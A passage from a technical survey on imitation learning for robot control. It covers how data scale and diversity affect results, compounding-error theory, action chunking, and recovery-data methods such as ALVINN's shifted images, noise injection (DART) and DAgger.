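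Variety among the people recording may help as well. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes a test in which the company LiberAI drew the same amount of data from a more diverse group of people. The robot's average progress through its tasks rose from 12.7 to 40.1 on a 100-point scale. On Guo and colleagues' square-nut task, however, mixing operators increased the number of demonstrations needed. Perhaps new people help when they bring different hands and surroundings, but hurt when they only add inconsistent ways of doing the same task.

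### What an hour of recording contains

An hour of video and an hour of measured movement are not equivalent. LiberAI, which makes a glove that records the wearer's hand positions, compared networks pre-trained on 10,000 hours of glove recordings with networks pre-trained on two million hours of web video. After the same robot training, the networks pre-trained on glove recordings did better. According to the survey, the web-video networks scored 64.6 for picking up and placing objects and 51.2 for other tasks. These scores include credit for partial completion, so they are not success rates.

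The company measured the size of the advantage in its own tests, but other work also points to an advantage. When Ma and colleagues pre-trained on 1,000 hours of video without hand-movement data, success with new backgrounds was 13.0%. Adding that data for about half of the video raised it to 34.8%. *LaST-HD* (2026) reports 73% success with 60 demonstrations recorded with a different glove, compared with 63% for 60 in which a camera estimated the bare hand's movements.

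Inconsistent measurements also do harm in large datasets. Ma and colleagues combined 1,000 hours of data from four sources that described wrist and camera positions differently. Converting all the data to one coordinate system, with no other change, raised the success rate with new backgrounds from 43.2% to 52.2%. A team with data from several sources may gain more from spending a week converting it than from another month of recording.

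Human recordings can be more useful than robot recordings. In the same simulated tasks, 1,000 hours of human data gave better results than 5,000 hours of robot data (48.2% against 45.6% with new backgrounds, and 25.9% against 22.4% when the other conditions changed too). At 100 hours, robot data did slightly better in both tests. Human recordings tend to include more kinds of scenes and actions, which probably explains their advantage, though the comparison didn't isolate this effect.

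### Results at the largest scale

The largest collections belong to companies, which also run most of the tests. Xiaomi's paper, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), reports that a network with no pre-training on actions succeeded 26% of the time in unfamiliar places, compared with 75% for one pre-trained on about 20,000 hours. This rise is often mentioned alongside the company's 100,000-hour collection, but the company did not repeat the comparison at that size.

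Using an eighth of the 20,000 hours raised success to 53%. Going from half the data to all of it added only 6 percentage points. The four test tasks, which included storing shoes and tidying a sofa, all appeared in post-training, so only the places and the individual objects were new. The test therefore measures coverage of surroundings and provides little evidence about performance on unfamiliar tasks.

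LiberAI (2026) tested its network, Liber-0, on 60 tasks proposed by the language model GPT-6. The network had learned from more than 2.2 million hours of human experience and some robot data, but from no robot demonstrations of these tasks. It succeeded in 36.0% of 600 trials. The success rate was 63.5% for picking up and placing objects, 34.0% for other kinds of handling, and 10.5% for the group with the hardest and longest tasks. Nobody has independently checked these results. If they are accurate, they suggest that even millions of hours of experience do not cover most long tasks.

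Dyna Robotics (2026) announced in August that its DYNA-2 network, pre-trained on a million hours of first-person video, improves "smoothly and predictably" with more hours. The newsletter article *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* gives the company's average scores on 14 tasks: 20% with 1,000 hours, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million. But the success rate for turning a lockbox key was 0% at every amount up to 100,000 hours, then 90% at a million.

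A smooth average can evidently hide sudden changes in single tasks, so an engineer who needs one particular task can't predict its success from the company's average. Three results of 0% would have looked like a good reason to give up. Dyna also reports that DYNA-2 passed 87% of the time at a customer's site, compared with 46% for its predecessor. The two networks have different designs, so the difference doesn't measure the value of more video. These results also come only from the company.

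A smaller collection can compare well with larger ones if it closely matches the robot. *AIRoA-0* (2026) describes a network trained on 16,151 hours from handheld grippers, with no robot data. The robots use the same gripper that people used for recording, which removes much of the difference between human and robot hands. At a site absent from the training data, the network averaged 78% on ten two-handed tasks, while four other networks averaged between 14% and 27%. Post-training did include handheld demonstrations of each task, usually three to six hours per task.

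Ma and colleagues have released their data, networks and test programs, so other groups can check their results. Their main network, pre-trained on 50,000 hours of human recordings, succeeded in 92.08% of simulated runs in the plain scene and 68.88% when backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table height all varied. On a real robot with a new tablecloth or new lighting, it succeeded in 67.5% of 40 trials, compared with 2.5% for a network without that pre-training. The margin of error is wide with only ten trials per task, but it is very unlikely to explain that gap.

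In the same work, adding hours alone improved success slowly. In the earlier table, going from 100 to 50,000 hours raised success in the hardest scenes from 21.5% to 42.9%, or about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase. At that rate, reaching 90% would take more than 40 billion hours. The main network reached 68.88% with the same 50,000 hours, after the team added wrist cameras and trained it for longer on the robot demonstrations.

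### Deciding what to record next

For a plant with a few reliable measurements, distance and density ratios can show directly where examples are missing. With cameras, the engineer has to find the gaps by testing the controller with whole places and objects, not just whole demonstrations, held out of training.

*EgoScale* (2026), from Nvidia, reports that error on held-back recordings fell steadily as human data grew to 20,854 hours, and that this error strongly correlated with results on real robots. Lin and colleagues found that held-back error and robot results often did not correlate. Measuring held-back error takes much less work than running rollouts, so an engineer might use it to compare similar training sets, but only after checking on the actual plant that it predicts success.

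The pattern of a controller's failures can show which examples to add. If the controller does badly in places where people recorded demonstrations, it may need more demonstrations there, or inputs that the log left out. If it does well there but badly elsewhere, demonstrations in new places will probably help more. If failures are concentrated at one value of a factor, that value needs to be recorded in more combinations with other factors. In the office kitchen, the network was worst at combining conditions when the container was a white cup, which was taller and narrower than the other containers, so the robot had to place the fork differently. The missing examples were of the cup with the table at other heights and the fork in other positions, and ten more demonstrations with the cup in its usual place would probably have added little.

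## Why small errors grow once the controller acts

Good coverage keeps the network's actions close to the expert's, but what the remaining error does depends on the plant. A plant with a single measurement is enough to show this. Let xₜ be its value at step t, with zero as the target, and let

xₜ₊₁ = 1.2 xₜ + uₜ

With no control, x grows by 20% a step. The expert plays u = −0.7x, which halves x at every step, so small disturbances leave it with a standard deviation of only 0.005. An engineer logs 25 examples with a sensor that adds a random error of about 0.01 to each recorded action, then fits the rule u = −kx. The standard error of the fitted gain k is

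0.01 / (0.005 × √25) = 0.4

A fit of k = 0.1 instead of 0.7 is therefore off by only 1.5 standard errors. For values of x up to 0.01, the learned action differs from the expert's by at most 0.006, which is less than the recording error. But under this controller, x grows by a factor of 1.1 at every step. Starting from 0.01, it reaches 0.17 after 30 steps and about 1.2 after 50.

Any gain below 0.2 lets x grow, and training on about one log in ten would produce such a gain. Testing on more held-out records of the same kind would hardly expose the fault, because the average squared error on them is 0.000109 for the learned rule and 0.000100 for the expert's own rule.

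The engineer could reduce the standard error to 0.1 by recording 400 examples instead of 25, or by keeping 25 and having the expert work from values of x spread four times as widely. Knowing the number 1.2 would help more than either, because the engineer could then reject every gain below 0.2 without recording any examples.

### Counting disagreements

Ross and Bagnell's 2010 analysis, which applies to any plant, found that the expected cost can grow with the square of the task's length even when the network is usually right. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) calls this analysis foundational.

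Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. In the situations the expert meets, the network chooses a different action from the expert with probability e at each step. Until the first disagreement, the rollout is identical to the expert's run and adds no cost. The first disagreement comes at step t with a probability of at most e. In the worst case the controller never recovers, and each of the T − t + 1 remaining steps costs 1 more than it should. Adding up over all possible t gives

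added cost ≤ eT + e(T − 1) + … + e = eT(T + 1)/2 ≤ eT²

With e = 0.01 and T = 100, the sum is 50.5. The simpler figure, eT², is 100, the same as failing at every step. If each mistake affected only its own step, the sum would be eT, or 1.

The square comes from assuming that the controller never recovers. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a more general bound. If one wrong action adds at most B to the cost of the rest of the run, the added cost is at most BeT. When B is 5, the bound is 5 instead of 50.5. Tolat and Widrow's Adaline kept the pole up despite a training error of 3.4%, a rate at which the worst-case sum allows failure throughout a 100-step run.

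When actions are discrete, such as left or right, a longer task may not make the network do worse. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed this for some situations in which training minimises log loss, the measure L(w) used earlier to fit mixtures of bell curves. Log loss summed over a demonstration is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the expert's whole sequence of actions. If the network gives each of 100 correct actions a probability of 0.99, it gives the whole sequence a probability of only about 0.37. Minimising log loss therefore fits the network to complete runs, and the cost can be bounded by how closely the network's complete runs match the expert's, without a separate penalty for every step.

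Both results require a network that usually outputs exactly the expert's action, but a network that outputs a force in newtons almost never matches it exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues prove this for a simple case, fitting a curve with a slope of at most 1 to n exact samples. The size of the error falls to about 1/n, but the fitted value is slightly wrong practically everywhere, so e stays at 1 and the bound is useless.

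Rounding the actions to a fixed set of values makes exact agreement possible again, but it can erase the small corrections. If the engineer in the opening example rounds every recorded action to the nearest 0.1, all 25 almost certainly become zero, and a network that always outputs zero matches the rounded log exactly. When this network controls the plant, x grows from 0.01 to more than 1 in 26 steps. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) concludes more generally that the deviations can accumulate without limit unless the plant is stable enough without feedback.

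### What stability would guarantee

The opening plant is unstable by itself, so one might hope that a better-behaved plant would forgive small errors. Simchowitz and colleagues tested that hope with a very strong form of stability. Run the plant twice, with states x and x̃ and actions u and ũ. The plant is exponentially incrementally stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that, for every pair of runs,

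‖xₜ₊₁ − x̃ₜ₊₁‖ ≤ C ρᵗ ‖x₁ − x̃₁‖ + C Σ ρᵗ⁻ᵏ ‖uₖ − ũₖ‖

where the sum runs over the steps k from 1 to t. If both runs receive the same actions, the gap between them dies away exponentially, whatever the actions are. A single difference in action fades in the same way, and a steady difference of size d never opens a gap of more than Cd/(1 − ρ). The word "incremental" refers to comparing two runs with each other, where older definitions compare one run with a resting point.

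A plant may have this property by itself, which engineers call open-loop stability, or only under a particular controller. The opening plant has it only with a controller. When the expert controls it, C is 1 and ρ is 0.5.

If the plant has the property with the *learned* controller in charge, compounding error is limited. For any cost that changes gradually with the state and action, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that

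added cost ≤ C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) × (sum of the action errors along the expert's runs)

where L is the steepest slope of the learned rule. With a learned gain of 0.5 in the opening example, x shrinks by a factor of 0.7 each step and the multiplier is about 8, for a run of 50 steps or 5,000. But an engineer with only examples can't assume that the network stabilises the plant, even if the expert does.

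### Two plants with identical examples

Simchowitz and colleagues show that stability with the expert, and even with no control at all, is not enough. Their argument uses two plants. In the version below, which replaces their constants with numbers, each plant has two measurements, y and z, and takes two actions, u₁ and u₂. A raised plus sign marks the value at the next step.

| | Plant A | Plant B |
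|---|---|---|
| y⁺ | 1.4y + 0.6z + u₁ | −0.9y + 0.6z + u₁ |
| z⁺ | −0.6y + 0.2z + u₂ | 0.2z + u₂ |
| Expert's u₁ | −1.4y − 0.6z | 0.9y − 0.6z |
| Expert's u₂ | 0.6y | 0 |

Both plants settle to zero without control. Each also settles under its own expert, which removes y in one step and cuts z to a fifth. Suppose y is zero in the demonstrations. On either plant, the expert then applies u₁ = −0.6z and u₂ = 0, which leaves y at zero and z at a fifth of its previous value. The two logs are identical, so recording more demonstrations with y at zero cannot be used to tell which plant produced them.

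The network still has to output a control when y is not zero. Any smooth rule is nearly linear close to zero, so a network that matches the examples outputs u₁ = ay − 0.6z there, for some number a that the examples don't determine. This multiplies y by 1.4 + a at each step on plant A and by a − 0.9 on plant B. Plant A is stable only if a is between −2.4 and −0.4, and plant B only if a is between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value of a stabilizes both. The best compromise, a = −0.25, makes the magnitude of y grow by 15% per step on either plant, so an error of 0.001 exceeds 1 within 50 steps.

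Copying a good expert is worse here than doing nothing. On plant A, y would grow by 40% a step if z did not hold it back. The expert cancels the effect of z on y and corrects y directly instead. The demonstrations show the expert cancelling that effect but never correcting y, so the network learns to cancel it too, without reliably correcting y itself.

In the full construction, y gets its initial error from runs that start in a different region. In that region, the expert follows a curved rule that the network can only approximate, and the approximation error enters y directly.

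### Which controllers the bound covers

The resulting theorem concerns a family of problems in which the plant and the expert are smooth and deterministic, and the plant is exponentially stable both with the expert and without. From n demonstrations, a learner can bring the action error on the expert's runs down to about εₙ. Yet for any method of producing a "simple" controller, at least one problem in the family has an added cost over T steps of at least

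constant × min(1.05ᵀ εₙ, 1/(M L²))

where L and M limit the slope and curvature of the controller's rule. A controller is simple in this sense if it meets all of these conditions:

- It chooses its action from the current state alone, by the same rule at every step.
- Its average action varies smoothly with the state, within the limits L and M.
- Any randomness it adds has the same distribution in every state.

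The bound applies to an ordinary smooth network trained on squared error, with or without a fixed amount of random noise. It holds for behaviour cloning and for reinforcement learning from a fixed log, even if the learner knows the cost. It does not hold for a learner that can try actions on the plant, question the expert further, or use the plant's equations. With the equations, the learner could determine whether the plant is A or B and consider only controllers that stabilise it.

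Collecting more demonstrations does little to offset this growth. Extending the task by 100 steps multiplies the bound by 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130. If εₙ falls as 1/√n, keeping the bound unchanged takes about 130², or roughly 17,000, times as many demonstrations.

For controllers whose randomness varies with the state, including most that output a mixture of bell curves, the proven error also grows exponentially, but only up to a lower ceiling, and it comes from rare, very bad runs. This suggests that outputting a distribution has a benefit beyond handling disagreement between operators, since the experts here are deterministic.

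Simchowitz and colleagues also built one of these plants in simulation. As training went on, the error on held-back examples fell, but performance in rollouts got worse. Because the plant was stable on its own, random actions and no action both did better over time than any trained controller. Diffusion policies beat ordinary behaviour cloning. The researchers designed this plant to be hard, so the ranking shows that the theorem describes a real effect, but not how often that effect occurs on ordinary machines.

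A controller outside the simple class can sometimes avoid this problem. Take a plant xₜ₊₁ = ±1.2xₜ + uₜ with an unknown sign. A controller that applies −1.2x on odd steps and +1.2x on even steps tries both possibilities within two steps. The correct one sends x to zero, and x grows at most 2.4-fold before that. A controller with memory can do better still by inferring the sign from the plant's response to its last action.

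### When expert data is enough

If the plant may be unstable by itself, no such trick works in general. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound of order min(2ᵀ εₙ, 1) for every controller, including random, abruptly switching and history-dependent ones. The demonstrations still omit the correction the plant needs, and applying no control is now unsafe too. A controller can try both answers when only one sign is unknown, but with many measurements there are too many directions in which the plant might be unstable, and the error multiplies while the controller searches.

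The proof requires a plant with many state variables. With d state variables, it covers tasks of up to ½e^(d/8) steps, so a 100-step task requires at least 43 variables. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, it covers only two steps. It may therefore be possible to avoid this error growth on small unstable plants using expert data alone, though the opening example shows that ordinary fitting won't do so reliably.

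Widely spread expert data avoids the problem, even on an unstable plant. Simchowitz and colleagues require that the expert stabilise the plant and that both the expert's rule and the network's be smooth and deterministic. At each step after the first, the expert's states must also spread in every direction, and their density must not change too sharply. If the error on the examples is small enough, the added cost grows only in proportion to the number of steps, plus a term for states near the edge of the distribution.

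Spread helps because a smooth rule can't match the expert across widely spread examples and still have the wrong slope among them. Increasing the spread from 0.005 to 0.02 in the opening example improves k for this reason. The examples from plants A and B fail the condition completely because y is always zero, so they have no spread in that direction. More demonstrations can't add any if the expert always keeps y at zero, but small random disturbances can. Adding these disturbances on purpose is one way to get examples of recovery.

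### Playing several actions without new feedback

Many robot controllers use action chunking, in which the network takes one set of measurements, predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several of them before it measures again. Li and colleagues' networks worked this way. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that action chunking can prevent compounding error on a plant that is stable by itself. This holds even though the machine runs without feedback between measurements, which control engineers are usually wary of allowing even briefly.

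The plant xₜ₊₁ = 0.8xₜ + uₜ is stable without control, but a network that has learned to overcorrect can make it unstable. If the network applies uₜ = −2xₜ with a new measurement at every step, x is multiplied by −1.2 each time, so it alternates in sign and grows. If the network instead predicts four actions at once, as if the plant were xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ + uₜ, the first action would bring the predicted x exactly to zero, so the other three actions are zero. On the real plant, the first action overshoots to −1.2x, and three steps without control then shrink this to −0.61x. After 48 steps, an initial x of 0.01 grows to about 63 with feedback at every step, but shrinks to 0.00003 with feedback every fourth step.

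The general proof has the same structure. It assumes that the predicted actions come from a controller that would stabilise some plant, though not necessarily the real one. Within a chunk, the real plant's own stability shrinks any deviation, and if the chunk is long enough, this outweighs the deviation that a badly chosen sequence added at the start of the chunk. The required length grows only logarithmically with the constants describing the plant's stability and the controller's steepness. With chunks that long, the error of the whole rollout is at most a constant times the error on the examples, however long the task.

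This guarantee holds only if the network plays the actions without new feedback, not if it predicts them and measures again after the first one. Zhang and colleagues tested this in simulation on Tool Hang, a precise assembly task, with networks trained on 100 runs of a deterministic expert that used the full state. They also found that playing slightly more actions before measuring again raised the success rate sharply, while the number of actions predicted mattered much less.

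Chunking suits robot arms when a fast low-level controller tracks the network's target positions. A slightly wrong target leaves the arm slightly out of position, but the error doesn't grow, so the system the network controls is close to stable. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, lacks this stability, and chunking made performance on it much worse.

Chunking would also be a poor choice for the cart and pole. Robot controllers that use it sometimes go half a second to a second between measurements, and an uncorrected lean grows quickly.

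Even for robot arms, the stability that the proof needs may be less common than this account suggests. A tracking controller can hold an arm steady without steadying a part that the arm has just knocked over. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) measured how action errors changed after entering the system, using twelve manipulation tasks from three sets of benchmarks. The errors clearly shrank in few states, and growth was common among states where the rate could be determined. Most of the growth came early, so measurements over a short window can exaggerate the long-run effect. Measuring again and replanning rarely turned growth into clear shrinkage.

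### Is compounding error the reason chunking works?

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, propose that chunking works mainly for a different reason. Human experts act partly from memory, while most robot networks see only the latest one or two camera frames. A person may pause for 16 steps before picking up a part. All 16 frames look alike, and in 15 of them the recorded action is to wait, so a network that picks the single most likely action waits forever. A predicted sequence of 15 actions usually includes the person's move, so executing the whole sequence gets the robot past the pause.

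The team tested this on four simulated tasks, using networks that took two frames as input and predicted 15 actions. With human demonstrations, success was highest when the robot executed a moderate number of actions before taking a new observation. With demonstrations from experts that used no memory, success was highest when it executed one action at a time. The team then added hidden pauses, hidden plans and a hidden count of alignment movements to the memoryless scripted expert for a furniture task, in which the robot screws a leg into a table top. With these additions, executing several actions at a time again worked better. Robots that took new observations too often tended to repeat the alignment movement without inserting the leg.

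They also tried to reduce compounding error directly on the furniture task. With only 100 demonstrations, networks trained on the memoryless expert did best playing four actions at a time, which supports Zhang and colleagues' account when examples are scarce. Between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, the best number of actions to play at a time hardly changed. After three rounds of expert corrections to the robot's own failures, a form of the DAgger method, the best sequence length was slightly shorter for the memoryless expert and not noticeably different for the other expert.

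This conflicts with the Tool Hang result, where longer chunks helped even though the expert used no memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Zhang and colleagues' 100 demonstrations were too few. They also point out that the expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, and that keeping only its successes may have made the remaining behaviour depend on more than the current state. Their own 100-demonstration test gives some support to the first explanation, but they don't test the second.

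If missing memory is the cause, a network given more of the past should need less chunking. With 200 human demonstrations of the furniture task, the best chunk length was six actions for a network given two frames, and one or two actions for networks given 16 or 20. The same pattern held on two real tasks for a two-armed robot, with about 500 demonstrations each. The table shows the success rates over 20 trials.

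| Task | Frames the network sees | 2 actions played | 4 actions played | 8 actions played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tip one pill out of a bottle | 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| | 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| | 12 | 75% | 70% | 60% |
| Slide a paper slip into a tight bag | 2 | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| | 8 | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| | 12 | 75% | 65% | 65% |

The reversal between two frames and eight is good evidence that memory matters. The gain in the best success rate is less certain, since it was only three more successes out of 20 for the pill and one for the paper. In simulation, after training on 1,000 demonstrations from the scripted expert with hidden behaviour, the best long-memory network succeeded 93.2% of the time and the best two-frame network 90.6%. Twelve frames did worse than eight on both real tasks, which the team attributes to the extra examples that a longer input requires.

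Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* by removing the chunks. In a chunk, every action after the first relies on a measurement that is some steps old. They trained "delayed" networks, which also act on old measurements but don't commit to a sequence, and in many settings these did better than chunking. Like Zeng and colleagues, they credit chunking with making it easier to imitate experts who use memory, but they also credit it with reducing compounding error.

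Both mechanisms probably operate, in proportions that depend on the plant, the expert and the number of examples. Zeng and colleagues' case against compounding error as the main cause is strongest for a tracked robot arm with at least 200 demonstrations, and only their furniture task tests the two causes against each other directly. An engineer can run a similar comparison by varying the number of frames the network receives and the number of actions it executes. If the best number of actions falls as the history grows, missing memory was at least part of the reason for chunking. If it stays high, the engineer should check for too few examples or an unstable learned controller.

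## Adding examples of recovery

An expert who keeps the plant close to its target rarely shows how to return to it. ALVINN, the network that steered Carnegie Mellon's Navlab van, had examples of recovery in its first training set but not in its second, and its designer then added calculated ones.

### How ALVINN learned to return to the road

In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau first trained the network on artificial roads. A program drew 1,200 scenes from many positions and angles, and the desired output for each was the turn that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven metres ahead. The scenes drawn from off-centre positions were therefore examples of how to recover. After 40 passes through the set, the network's output was within two steps of the correct turn, on a 45-step scale, for about 90% of new artificial images. The network also drove the real van along a 400-metre path through woods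 at half a metre per second.

Pomerleau's network later reached 1.8 metres per second on that path, in snow and rain as well as sun. But drawing the scenes took about six hours of computing, and the scenes did not always match real roads. When the artificial roads curved less than the test road, the network steered poorly on sharp bends. Multi-lane and off-road driving would have required a far more elaborate drawing program.

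He then trained the network on live camera images of real roads while a person drove. The driver kept to the middle of the road, so no example showed what to do near the edge. On long straight stretches, the network also kept adjusting to nearly identical images and lost what it had learned about curves.

To supply the missing views, a program shifted each image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 0.25 metres, and corrected the steering direction for each shift. This turned each image into 15 examples, showing the road as if the van were up to 1.75 metres to either side of its actual path.

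To keep the examples varied, Pomerleau stored 200 of them and replaced 15 at a time. He removed the ten that the network already fitted best, so that examples of straight road would not fill the store, and another five at random. Without the random removal, a driver's momentary steering mistakes would have stayed in the store indefinitely, because the network could not fit them.

After each replacement, the program adjusted the weights once using all 200 examples. The network learned to drive in about 50 of these cycles, which took five minutes at 4 miles per hour. The van covered roughly 540 metres in that time, so the network learned from about 50 camera images taken some 11 metres apart.

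### The geometry behind the shifted images

Shifting an image correctly takes some knowledge of the camera and the ground. Suppose a camera looks level along a flat road from a height of h metres. If the van moves s metres to the right, a point on the ground that appears v pixels below the horizon moves to the left by

shift = s v / h pixels

With the camera two metres up, moving the van 0.25 metres shifts a point 16 pixels below the horizon by two pixels, and a point four pixels below it by half a pixel. The formula is wrong for anything above the ground. For example, it treats the middle of a tree trunk as ground further away, and so shifts it too little.

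The steering correction needs a rule as well. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau assumed that the displaced van should head for the point the driver was steering towards, a fixed distance D ahead. If the van follows a circular arc, this gives approximately

new curvature = driver's curvature − 2s/D²

where curvature is one divided by the turning radius, and positive values turn right. With D at seven metres, a van one metre too far to the right on a straight road should turn left with a radius of about 25 metres. Halving D would make the correction four times as strong.

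So the engineer's choice of D, rather than the driver's skill, determined how hard the network steered back to the centre. ALVINN's examples of recovery came from a small analytical model of steering. That model omits the van's speed and any delay in its steering, so the same D could make a faster vehicle overcorrect.

The same paper describes a variant with random shifts of up to 1.25 metres and random rotations of up to six degrees. The rotations are useful because a van returning to the centre points slightly across the road. In this variant, each new example replaced an old one with a similar steering direction.

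Shifting the images does not vary the surroundings. Pomerleau trained one network on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on its right, and the network learned to steer mainly by the position of the ditch. When the van drove the other way, with the ditch on its left, it swerved from side to side. The shifts could not have prevented this, because every shifted image kept the ditch on the right of the road.

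### Disturbing the expert's actions

For many plants, nobody can calculate what the sensors would have read after a mistake. With noise injection, those readings are measured on the plant itself. The plant receives the expert's action plus a random disturbance, while the log records the action the expert intended. The disturbance pushes the plant off course, and the expert's next actions show how to bring it back.

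In the earlier scalar example, the fitted gain was unreliable because the expert kept the spread of x down to 0.005. Adding a disturbance with a standard deviation of about 0.43 to every action raises that spread to 0.5. With 25 examples, the standard error of the gain then falls from 0.4 to

0.01 / (0.5 × √25) = 0.004

The true gain of 0.7 is now 125 standard errors above 0.2, the value below which x grows. Reaching the same precision without disturbances would take 250,000 examples.

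The log must record the intended action, not the disturbed one. Otherwise, each disturbance would count as an error in the desired output, and the standard error would be about 0.17. Larger disturbances would not reduce the standard error, because they would increase the errors as much as the spread. Zhang and colleagues also found that, on the simulated two-legged runner HalfCheetah, training on the disturbed actions was catastrophic, while training on the intended actions from equally disturbed runs improved performance.

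They also recommend leaving some runs undisturbed. For example, in the plant xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ, an expert that chooses u = −x brings x to zero in one step. If every disturbance is +0.5 or −0.5, every later state in the log is also one of those two values. A network could match the expert at both values and still push the plant away from zero, where the undisturbed plant spends nearly all its time. A single undisturbed run would expose this error because it includes the state at zero. In the HalfCheetah tests, the share of undisturbed runs made little difference once there were enough disturbed ones.

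Their theorem covers plants that are unstable by themselves, for which no method can rule out exponential error growth using ordinary demonstrations alone. It assumes that the plant, the expert's rule and the network's rule are all smooth, and that the plant is exponentially incrementally stable under the expert. Half the runs are clean, and the disturbances in the other half stay below a limit that depends on the smoothness. The squared deviation from the expert's run, added up over T steps, is then at most

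constant × (T / σ²) × (squared action error on the examples)

where σ is the size of the disturbance. Deviation therefore grows at most in proportion to the length of the task. The bound also favours the largest disturbance that the smoothness allows.

Plain random noise added to the actions is enough because the network's own errors also reach the plant through its actions. Wherever the plant amplifies an error in the action, it also amplifies the noise, so the logged data spread most in the directions where errors would grow fastest. The theorem does not require inputs that excite the plant in every direction, which control engineers traditionally want when they fit a model of it.

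### How much noise to add

In *DART*, Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) match the noise to the network's errors. They record a batch of disturbed demonstrations, train a network on them, and compare its actions with the expert's in the recorded states. The next batch uses noise with the same pattern as those differences, so if the network tends to err on two motors together, the noise disturbs both together. They also scale the noise to the total error they expect from the finished network.

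That last step matters a lot. In the scalar example, a network with a gain of 0.1 differs from the expert by only about 0.003 on the expert's own states. Noise of that size would raise the spread of x from 0.005 to about 0.006, which is too small an increase to help much. The error becomes large only once the network is in control and x has grown, so the engineer has to estimate it in advance.

Laskey and colleagues tested DART with four people who taught a Toyota robot to push objects aside and grasp one behind them, using a camera in its hand. The resulting controllers performed 62% better on average than those from ordinary behaviour cloning. This suggests that people can demonstrate a task while the machine disturbs their commands. However, the analysis supporting DART assumes that the noise does not change how the expert acts, and they acknowledge that this may not hold for people.

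Noise also complicates action chunking. Suppose x is 1 in the scalar example. The expert applies −0.7, which should bring x to 0.5 and make the next action −0.35. If a disturbance of 0.4 leaves x at 0.9 instead, the expert's next action is −0.63. A network that predicts both actions from x = 1 has no information about the disturbance, so the second action varies randomly for the same input.

Zeng and colleagues tried noise injection on their simulated furniture task, using the scripted expert with hidden pauses and plans. Moderate noise raised success whether the robot executed one action at a time or eight or more, but poorly chosen amounts lowered it. The team gave the network only one frame, without velocity readings, because past motion would have mixed the injected noise with signs of the expert's intentions.

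### Labelling the states the network reaches

With shifted images and noise, the engineer has to guess which mistakes the network will make. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, lets the network make them and then asks the expert what to do. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the algorithm:

1. Start with an empty set of examples D and any initial controller.
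2. In round i, run the plant for T steps. At each step, use the expert's action with probability βᵢ and the learner's action otherwise.
3. Have the expert supply the right action for every state the plant reached, whoever was in control.
4. Add these pairs to D and keep all the earlier ones.
5. Train a new controller on the whole of D.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for N rounds, then keep the controller that performs best in validation.

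β₁ is usually 1, so the first round is an ordinary demonstration. In the simplest version, β is 0 in every later round, and the learner has full control.

For the scalar plant, one further round is enough. With the gain of 0.1, x reaches about 1 in 50 steps, and if the expert labels those states with the same recording error as before, the standard error of the gain is again about 0.004. The worse the controller is, the further x strays and the more precisely the labels determine the gain. On a real machine, however, letting x stray could be dangerous, since x might be a vehicle's distance from the middle of a road.

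Ross and colleagues prove a bound for the best controller in the sequence. Let e be the lowest average error that any single controller of the chosen type could achieve on the states from all the rounds. After enough rounds, the best controller's error on the states it reaches itself is at most e plus a small remainder. If the error counts disagreements with the expert, and B is again the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the run, then

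added cost ≤ BeT + constant

B is small only if the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes. If a mistake can ruin the rest of the run, B can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the T²e of behaviour cloning.

The number of rounds needed is on the order of BT, ignoring logarithmic factors, even with unlimited runs in each round. For a 100-step task with B equal to 5, that means hundreds of rounds. The proof also assumes that the training error is strongly convex, or bowl-shaped, which holds for simple weighted sums but not for networks with hidden layers. So for most neural controllers, the evidence for DAgger comes mainly from experiments.

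In the original experiments, 20 rounds were enough. One controller used a weighted sum of the pixels in a small image to steer a kart on a track floating in space in the video game Super Tux Kart. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. The kart almost never fell off after five rounds, and never did after 15. Adding more laps driven by the human expert did not help, because they were all very similar.

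In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned controller often got stuck against obstacles, and training on more of the planner's runs did not teach it how to get free. DAgger did, because its later rounds included examples of Mario stuck. In one version, the expert acted half the time in the second round, a quarter in the third and so on. Mario travelled an average of 3,030 on stages about 4,250 long, slightly further than the 2,980 he averaged when the expert stopped acting after the first round. Ross and colleagues suggest that without the expert acting, the early rounds filled up with examples of Mario stuck in the same place.

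### What DAgger asks of a person

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the expert's job as deciding, for each state, whether the learner's action was right and, if not, what it should have been. An optimiser such as MPC does this by solving one more problem. A person has to move a joystick for each image without the kart responding, so they can't judge a correction by watching its effect, as drivers normally do. Fifteen laps require about 15,000 such judgements. Laskey and colleagues call the work tedious and cite earlier research in which people found it hard.

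With DAgger, the machine also has to carry out the learner's mistakes during data collection. When Laskey and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid, these runs earned 80% less reward than the expert's. DART kept the expert in control, and the reward fell by only 5%. DART's computation was also up to three times faster, because DAgger has to retrain the learner repeatedly.

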